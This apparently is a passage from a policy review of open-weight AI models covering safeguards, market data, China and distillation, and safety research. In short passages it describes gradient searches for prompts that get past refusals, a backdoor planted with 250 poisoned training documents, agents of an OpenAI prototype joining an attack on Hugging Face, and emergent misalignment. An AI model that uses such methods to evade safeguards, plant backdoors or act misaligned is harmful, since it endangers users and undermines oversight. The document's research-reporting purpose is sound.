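Filtering may have done less here because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A model that can find bugs to repair them can already do much of what an attacker wants, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at writing software. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. The measures may also make it harder to defend software, since Moonshot itself says that open models help organisations secure old software that few people examine.

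Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is modest because a company can keep it while releasing a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, and the limit rises each time closed models improve. Such a marginal-risk standard allows the same gradual increase in total risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about.

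### Knowledge that a developer can detach

Filtering training data forces a developer to choose between a model that knows virology, which a vaccine researcher needs, and one that doesn't. Training both would mean paying for training twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to get both from a single training run. Amodei cited this research, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in his July post.

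Researchers added small groups of extra artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers updated the virology module more often than the rest of the model, and sometimes updated only that module, so most of what the model learned about virology ended up there. The developer can delete the module before releasing the weights and keep it for approved users of a closed version.

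In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting different modules made this one model perform about as well as any of five separately filtered models. Like filtering, the method held up well when the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in. A model that had instead been made to forget a subject after training recovered almost everything.

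Roland and colleagues also tested both methods with the subject labels removed from half of the training text, and deleting a module removed more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering did. Real training data is poorly labelled, so this could be the main advantage of modules.

AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, said that nobody can trick a model into revealing dangerous knowledge its weights don't contain. That is true, but it is hard to know whether the weights contain it. The largest model in the study by Roland and colleagues, who call their research preliminary, had 5 billion parameters. Models with the virology module removed had less virology knowledge than ordinary models of the same size. This gap widened as the models grew, which is encouraging, but larger models still retained more virology knowledge after the removal than smaller ones did. Anthropic hasn't used the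 method in its products, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn such a model into a chatbot.

Even if the method works at full scale, it will not satisfy everyone who wants open models. Howard objected to licensing in 2023 because he thought developers would keep the full model and give the public a lesser one. A company that publishes weights without the most powerful modules would be doing this to a lesser degree, because the public would still get most of the model.

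### Rules for deciding what to release

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published their framework in November 2026. They tell developers to judge an open model by what a well-funded team could make it do after altering it. They also recommend setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, because the developer can't monitor users or block them later.

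| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if people alter the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security companies tested it first, other users then got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it offers no control once the weights are public.

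The framework is voluntary, and developers who follow it must make an overall judgement about who might misuse a model, where people will use it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. Honest developers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer in a hurry could choose the conclusion that suited it. Most developers had not been doing even the basic test of trying to retrain a model for harm before release. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported doing this.

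Still, a leading developer of open models accepts that some weights should stay private, much as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Whether nothing can be done

Evidence since 2025 counts against the view that no safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights, a view Gopal and colleagues came close to taking. Filtering training data made small models much harder to adapt for biological harm, and removable modules may do the same at a lower cost. But nobody has published a test of whether the most capable models, if trained on filtered data, would withstand determined retraining.

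The reply that developers can build safety in before release has proved **partly right**. Developers can keep specialised knowledge out of small models, but this safeguard fails when users supply the missing information themselves. The case is much weaker for hacking, where Moonshot's measures left most of the ability in place.

Even a durable safeguard protects only the model that has it. Attackers will choose whichever capable model has the fewest restrictions, as the hackers who preferred DeepSeek did. Any unfiltered model already public will also remain available. Filtering can therefore reduce the danger from future open models only if nearly every developer near the frontier does it, including those who would gain customers by skipping it.

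## Competition, prices and concentration of power

Advocates of openness predicted that downloadable models would keep a few companies from controlling AI, while Whittaker expected big companies to use openness to entrench themselves.

Openness could limit concentration by lowering prices, bringing in more suppliers, giving customers a real choice, or weakening the leading laboratories, but any of these can happen without the others. On one platform in 2026, for example, open models took over more than half of the traffic while Anthropic kept more than 60 percent of the money.

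### Why open models are cheap

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price, whereas anyone with enough computers can host an open model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, and Anthropic, Amazon and Google all charged the same price for Claude Sonnet 4. But 16 companies hosted DeepSeek-V3. If one of them charged much more than its computing costs, another could offer the same model for less, so the price falls towards those costs.

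In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, about an eighth as much. Competition probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because small models are cheap to run whoever owns them. Nagle and Yue also had no data on what closed models cost their developers to run. Open models offered by more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

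The price gap between open and closed models varied widely in 2026. In February the open model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.10 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, about 23 times as much, although MiniMax came close to it on several benchmarks (ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*). In August GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10, 2.3 times as much (The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*). A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use, as Kimi K3 did compared with Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's office test.

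Open models can become more expensive too. The Business Times reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised its prices several times in 2026 as its computing costs grew, and that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power. DeepSeek raised its prices sharply in August. This is consistent with the mechanism, which ties prices to the cost of computing, because that cost can rise as well as fall.

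Some closed models became cheaper as well. In late July OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic later dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5. The Business Times attributed these decisions to Chinese competition, which is plausible, though OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other. At the top of the market, OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days of becoming available on AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter run by the software company Vercel, Astra accounted for a third of customers' spending on OpenAI models there. Open models seem to push down the prices of closed models they can match, but to have much less effect on the prices of the best ones.

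The prediction of lower prices is **borne out**, although open models may explain only part of the fall. Companies such as Google also sold cheap closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models had disappeared in 2025, their users could have switched to closed models at least as good for an extra 1.0 to 3.5 percent of OpenRouter's total revenue. But the estimate assumes that closed developers would not have raised their prices without open competitors, so it probably understates what open models saved people.

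### Who uses them

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese open models, and published their report on 20 November 2026. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb built a customer service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive called "fast and cheap" (Jones 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Anysphere built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi, and claimed that it performed about as well as the top closed models at a fraction of the cost. DoorDash sent some tasks in an internal system to Kimi.

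The committees found that companies adopted these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. In a letter to DoorDash that July, the two chairmen had accepted that open models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (House Homeland Security Committee). Their statement is stronger evidence than the same one from Mozilla would be, because they want American companies to depend less on these models.

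The committees chose companies they already knew used Chinese models, so the three cases don't show how common the practice is. The committees also found much of this use hard to track. Platforms like OpenRouter and the AI Gateway provide some usage figures.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reported that open models accounted for 11 percent of tokens in April and 29 percent in June. By August their share had reached 56 percent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models accounted for 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be matched to a named model.

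| Platform and source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| AI Gateway (Vercel) | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| AI Gateway (TechCentral.ie) | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter (Tunguz) | Mid-2026 | 69% | Not given |

On the AI Gateway in August, closed models accounted for 86% of spending but 44% of tokens, and open models made up the rest. The average closed token therefore cost almost eight times as much as the average open one, which is close to the ratio Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

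### Why OpenRouter is not the market

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market they studied, which excludes subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are "more likely to be willing to use open models", because its purpose is to make switching between models easy. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider, and Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* suggests this is why OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter.

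Free offers also raise the usage figures. Two of the ten most-used models in the week to 6 September 2026 were free, according to 一色 in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. Use of the top model had grown 379 percent in a week, so rankings from a single week mean little. But Journal du Net calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10 percent of the traffic, so free models can't explain the whole rise.

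OpenRouter also can't count requests to models that people run on their own machines, so its figures make open models look less popular than they are. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told The Business Times that he runs GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70 percent of his daily work.

Token counts also don't show how many customers use open models. In June, when open models handled 29 percent of the AI Gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Nobody has a reliable figure for open models' share of all AI use.

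### Why buyers stay with closed models

Closed models sell surprisingly well given how much cheaper open ones are. In 2025 Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science (75 percent to 67) and programming (52 to 46), and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. In most of their calculations, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones, after adjusting for price and benchmark scores.

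They then calculated that if every customer had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, spending would have fallen by about 70 percent. They extrapolated this to a saving of $24.8 billion in a 2025 market of $35.1 billion. The extrapolation is rough because it assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else. It also treats benchmark scores as a measure of what customers want. Open models tend to do worse on private tests and long tasks, so some of the $24.8 billion was probably a fair price for better work from closed models.

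Nagle and Yue suggest several other explanations but can't tell which matter most. A company may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model, or want a supplier it can sue. Managers may think they won't get fired for choosing OpenAI. Some people misunderstand the technology. Nagle and Yue met people who thought a Chinese model would expose their data to foreign agents even when it ran on their own computers.

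The growth of open models on the AI Gateway suggests that many customers can overcome these obstacles. But customers who want to save money don't always leave their supplier. In August, nine out of ten teams that had been using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it. More of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model.

Few customers can afford the machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most will therefore rent it from a hosting company, but more than one company can offer it. The prediction that openness would give customers a real choice is **borne out** for ordinary work, but customers who need the most capable model still have to buy a closed one.

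### New suppliers on borrowed weights

OpenRouter listed more than 60 providers in November 2025 and more than 80 by September 2026. Developers have become more varied too. The top ten models in OpenRouter's ranking that September came from seven companies, including Tencent and Xiaomi, which most Americans know for games and phones.

However, these are large or well-funded companies. All the heavily used open models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies, not from the universities and volunteers whom Sernau had expected to win. Mistral, the best-known European developer of open models, had only 0.6 percent of OpenRouter's tokens over a year.

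Many newcomers start from another developer's weights, as Anysphere did. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3, and Singapore's flagship model on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten did not have to train a model from scratch, which is the lower barrier to entry that the economists in Mozilla's statement predicted. The case also supports Whittaker's argument, because DeepSeek can decline to publish a successor to V3, even though it can't take V3 back from Rakuten. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) explains that critics use "open washing" to mean corporate openness that strengthens leading AI firms.

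The prediction of more suppliers has **partly come true**. Far more companies can now host or adapt a strong model, but only a small group can train one.

### Whether openness lasts when it stops paying

In 2023 LeCun saw no commercial downside for Meta in sharing its models. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. Four months later it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* lists Muse Glimmer among the main American open-weight models, alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

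Meta therefore did not give up on open release, but it no longer publishes every flagship model. Outsiders can't be sure why. Zuckerberg's 2025 warning about superintelligence suggests he was concerned about safety. Meta has also spent heavily to catch up, which would give it a commercial reason to charge for the result.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that businesses can't plan around American open releases because they are "voluntary and one-off occurrences". It proposes giving leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, on the condition that they release capable open models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk tests.

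Chinese developers may also start releasing weights on less generous terms. The House Homeland Security Committee found that they were sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. American hosts don't receive those subsidies directly, but they benefit from using weights they didn't pay to train. The committee also noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If hosts have to pay for the weights, their prices will no longer fall all the way to the cost of computing.

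Customers can keep the weights they already have, which protects them from a sudden change of policy. But an open model that nobody replaces will soon compete only with the cheapest closed ones. The predictions about price and choice have come true at a time when several companies had reasons to give away expensive models, and those predictions could stop holding if the reasons disappear.

### Whether the leading laboratories lost power

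Cheap open models have not stopped the leading closed developers from growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in the summer of 2026, and in September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Anthropic received at least 61 percent of spending on the AI Gateway every month from December to August, even as open models took over most of the traffic. Total spending grew by 37 percent in July, so Anthropic could earn more without winning back any of the cheap work.

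How concentrated the market looks depends on whether one counts spending or tokens. A standard index adds up the squares of each company's percentage share, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. According to Vercel, Anthropic had 65 percent of spending on the gateway in July and 30 percent of tokens. Anthropic alone therefore adds 4,225 to the index if it is calculated from spending, but only 900 if it is calculated from tokens. The gateway is a small part of the market, but the choice of measure would also matter with better data.

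The prediction that openness would reduce the leading laboratories' market power is **not borne out**. Strong, cheap open models became widely available, but the leaders' revenue kept rising. They might have earned more without that competition, though, and customers only began moving to open models in large numbers in the spring of 2026.

Openness may also move power to other companies. When hosts compete until they charge little more than the cost of computing, much of the customer's money goes to suppliers of computing. Nvidia sells chips for this computing and also develops open models. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave it open, as The Next Web reported. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because popular open models increase demand for its chips. Developers could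 also move their weights to another site. But Hugging Face will belong to a company with a large stake in which models people run. OpenRouter is also changing hands. It announced in August that it would join the payments company Stripe.

Market share is also a poor measure of the control over information that LeCun feared. OpenRouter and the AI Gateway mostly count requests from software, and Airbnb's use of a Qwen model to answer customers does not reduce ChatGPT's influence on people who ask it about politics. A laboratory could lose customers to open models and still gain political influence, for example by supplying an army or advising a government.

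The prediction that openness would prevent a concentration of political power is **untested**. Its supporters never said how they would measure such power, and Howard warned about what would happen if governments required licenses to develop powerful models, which the United States has not done.

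## Whether open release would help China

Some people in the debate cared more about which country would control AI than about which company would. In 2023 and 2024, restriction advocates who worried about national security expected China to use open American models to catch up and to strengthen its army, while openness advocates replied that restricting American models would give China the lead. Andreessen and Zuckerberg used the rivalry with China as an argument for open release.

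Both predictions could come true, because China might gain from Llama and gain even more if American companies stopped releasing models. Neither side gave a date or said how much China would have to gain for its prediction to be correct.

### Llama in Chinese military research

The clearest evidence for the first prediction came from a Reuters report in November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It described a paper by six researchers, some at institutions under the Chinese army's main research academy, who had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions, and they hoped to use later versions for planning and training. In another paper, two researchers at an aircraft maker with links to the army described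 using Llama 2 to develop ways of jamming enemy electronics from the air.

Llama's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but the company had few ways to enforce this.

Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and its creators didn't say whether the army was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what it could achieve, calling its 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. Her objection is weaker than it sounds, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch.

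A better reason for doubt is that the army could soon have used a Chinese model instead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best open Chinese model passed the best open American one in users' votes on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. According to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, the US Defense Department had also explored similar uses of open models, and Meta relaxed its policy for US government agencies in the same month as the Reuters report.

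Chinese companies borrowed from Llama too, though mostly not for their strongest models. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its Yi models in 2023 but trained the weights itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek published small versions of R1 built on Llama and Qwen, while the full R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3.

The prediction that open American models would help China's military has **partly come true**. Researchers linked to the Chinese army used them, but nobody has publicly shown that Llama gave the army an ability it could not have got elsewhere.

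### How the flow of weights reversed

At the end of 2022, American models had more than 60 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models from November 2023 and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

| Models from | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
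|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China's lead in downloads depends heavily on Alibaba, whose Qwen models were downloaded 942 million times. Models from all other Chinese developers together were downloaded about 208 million times, less than half of Llama's 476 million.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the total, partly because automated software tests download small models repeatedly. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download.

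Hugging Face (2026) counts many more kinds of model, across its whole site, and found a smaller Chinese lead. Chinese models had 41 percent of downloads over the previous year, and the Manhattan Institute gives the American share as 36.5 percent. Lambert and Brand count prominent language models, and their figures for roughly the same period work out at 62 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States.

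Developers also changed which models they build on. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new adaptations based on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. American companies contributed to this rise. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 on the Chinese model Kimi, and the Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are also built on Chinese models. According to The Straits Times, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

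### Whether restriction gave China the lead

The United States has never restricted the release of open weights, so the prediction that a restriction would give China the lead is **untested**. The closest it came was an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that the rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but did not apply to open-weight models. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

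On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models released days earlier. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that downloadable Chinese models have no American "off switch", which gives foreign customers a reason to prefer them. But Chinese models had already led in downloads for almost a year when the order was issued, so it can't explain how they got ahead.

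Business strategy is probably a large part of the explanation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, which were close behind the American leaders, gave up revenue for trust, recognition and users around the world. A company with the second-best model has less to lose by giving it away than the leader does. DeepSeek's success also encouraged other Chinese companies to release open models. Hugging Face reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and MiniMax also moved from closed models to open ones.

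Chip shortages may have strengthened this incentive. A developer without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let foreign hosts run the model. Moonshot, which had to stop accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3, was in this position. But a shortage also makes it harder to train a strong model, so it can't be the main reason for China's success.

The role of the state is harder to judge. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes openness as a national choice. In Luong's account, free weights and low prices attract users, and their use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. State money helps companies bear the cost. But the rush of releases after R1 looks at least as much like companies copying a successful rival as following a plan, and in October 2026 the Chinese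 government proposed export controls on some AI technology.

American companies, now including Meta, also chose to keep their best models closed. The Manhattan Institute says the leading laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. There does seem to be demand for open American models. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a target for each model's size, and found that gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times the target.

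This gives the second prediction some indirect support. If American companies lost users by choosing not to release strong open models, they would probably have lost more under a law that stopped them from releasing any. But China leads only in open weights. The best closed models are still American, so the companies' restraint hasn't put China ahead in AI as a whole.

### The distillation dispute

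Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent other companies from learning from it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Some of the skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|
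| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

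Access to the API was enough because distillation requires a model's answers, not its weights. A developer can send the stronger model thousands of similar questions about one skill. It can also have that model write out its reasoning step by step, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that trial-and-error training rewards the good ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek did both, and that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

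OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month. In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu (2026) reported for CNN that DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI.

The dispute grew after Kimi K3 appeared. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted experts who said that US officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Chinese government insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's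 *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Xian's reply counts against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but not against the broader accusation. Fable had also been available for a few days in June, and a developer can train on another model's answers after building most of its own model. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic also said Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, mostly to Opus models, and presented the answers as Kimi's.

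Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" (NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). Anthropic gave a detailed account, in which it said that request data matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its evidence comes mostly from its own records.

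Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, so distilling Claude is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

The accusations weaken the claim that closing weights protects a lead, because any company that sells access to its best model lets rivals train on its answers. Closed weights also didn't stop a user who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with China's army from reaching Claude through Moonshot. The user asked whether a person recorded by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

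Closing weights still makes some difference. Rivals have to pay for a closed model's answers, avoid detection and do their own training, whereas they could download an open model on the day of its release. Amodei wrote in a July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If that is right, closed weights protect a lead of a few months. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so Chinese progress doesn't show that chip controls have failed. That could be true, but outsiders can't test it without knowing how much distillation contributed to that progress.

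### Positions in late 2026

By late 2026 American officials worried less about China using Llama than about Americans using Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Some feared that China was trying to get American companies to depend on its models, and that Chinese developers could then stop publishing new ones.

Other critics worried about hidden flaws. The Manhattan Institute cites research by CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results are a good reason to test code before use, but they don't show that anyone planted the flaws. A model trained to avoid certain subjects might behave erratically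 when they come up.

Deliberate sabotage is possible, since Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that 250 poisoned training documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has done this to any model. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness doesn't explain the weaknesses.

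The Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, The Straits Times reported in November. Officials hoped publicity would discourage companies from using the models without a ban, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The administration had already decided in August to exclude Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Disclosure would not show customers whether a model was safe, as testing could.

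Amodei thinks the main danger is that China will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it publishes the weights. The export rule of 16 November fits this view better than a disclosure rule. It requires a licence for chips in data centres anywhere in the world if they would give companies based in China access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. This limits what Chinese developers can train but doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models they release.

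His argument doesn't apply equally to American models. If an American company published the weights of the world's strongest model, China's army could download them the same day, so open release would matter a great deal to the danger he fears most.

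## Safety research and defence

Openness advocates predicted that open weights would speed up safety research and that broad access would help defenders more than attackers. The July 2026 letter that Nvidia hosts makes milder versions of both claims, and Amodei disputed them in his post for Anthropic.

### Which research needs the weights

Much safety research needs only a model's answers. For example, a researcher can test whether a chatbot will help a fraudster by prompting it through an app or an API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access and argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on any model, and the developer takes fewer risks than it would by giving more access.

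In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues argued that auditors can examine a model much more closely if they have its weights. They can then see its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients (which show how small changes to those numbers would change the output). Gradients let a tester search systematically for prompts that get past a model's refusals.

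| Research task | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Asking harmful questions and scoring the answers | Ordinary access to the model |
| Training the model on new examples to see how it changes | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that permits the experiment |
| Reading or changing the model's internal activity | The weights |
| Repeating an experiment years later | A copy that the developer can't alter or retire |
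| Tracing a behaviour back to its source in training | The training data, and usually the weights |

Researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission. A company can also give auditors access to its weights without publishing them, but it then chooses who checks its work. Even AISI, which also tests leading closed models, says some of its Model Transparency team's research requires access to weights.

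The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how closed weights can limit outside safety research. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of the models behind the attack was an internal OpenAI prototype, which the company has since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that her team couldn't run the model that took part. The investigators could read what its agents had done, but couldn't change the task to see whether they would attack again. Public weights would have made that test possible, but would also have made the model available to hackers.

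### Experiments on open models

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They call this emergent misalignment. A company that fine-tunes a model on faulty data could cause it by accident.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the company's own models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened it and better when they weakened it. Its activity sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's answers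 did.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes similar experiments on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders that others had published. The one for Llama has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of values in each activation it splits.

To test a feature, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations at every word fragment. They did this to strengthen suspicious features in well-behaved models and to weaken them in misaligned ones. Too large a multiple makes any model incoherent, so they looked for the one that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent. The well-behaved versions of Llama gave misaligned answers no more than 0.42 percent of the time, so even a modest increase would have been noticeable.

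Nobody could do this through an ordinary API, which doesn't let customers alter a model's activations. The main contribution of the open version is that anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and autoencoders and repeat the tests. But the outside researchers were following a closed laboratory in this case, since they took their rule for choosing α from the OpenAI paper.

Outsiders led the work on filtering training data, and O'Brien and colleagues made a real advance in safeguards with it. Amodei could answer that developers of closed models need such methods less, because they can also monitor users.

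Open models also let researchers compare many developers' work. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports how well families of open models resisted various attacks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest, and small versions of DeepSeek's R1 were among the most vulnerable. Two Qwen models each came in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The two versions of each model started from the same base model but differed greatly in safety, which suggests that later training matters a lot.

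### Whether the results apply to the strongest models

The same comparison gives a reason to doubt that findings on small models carry over to large ones. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but in the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families safety got worse with size. The researchers warn that developers' safety training isn't directly comparable, so size may not be the cause. Still, someone who tested only a small Qwen model would have overestimated the safety of the larger ones.

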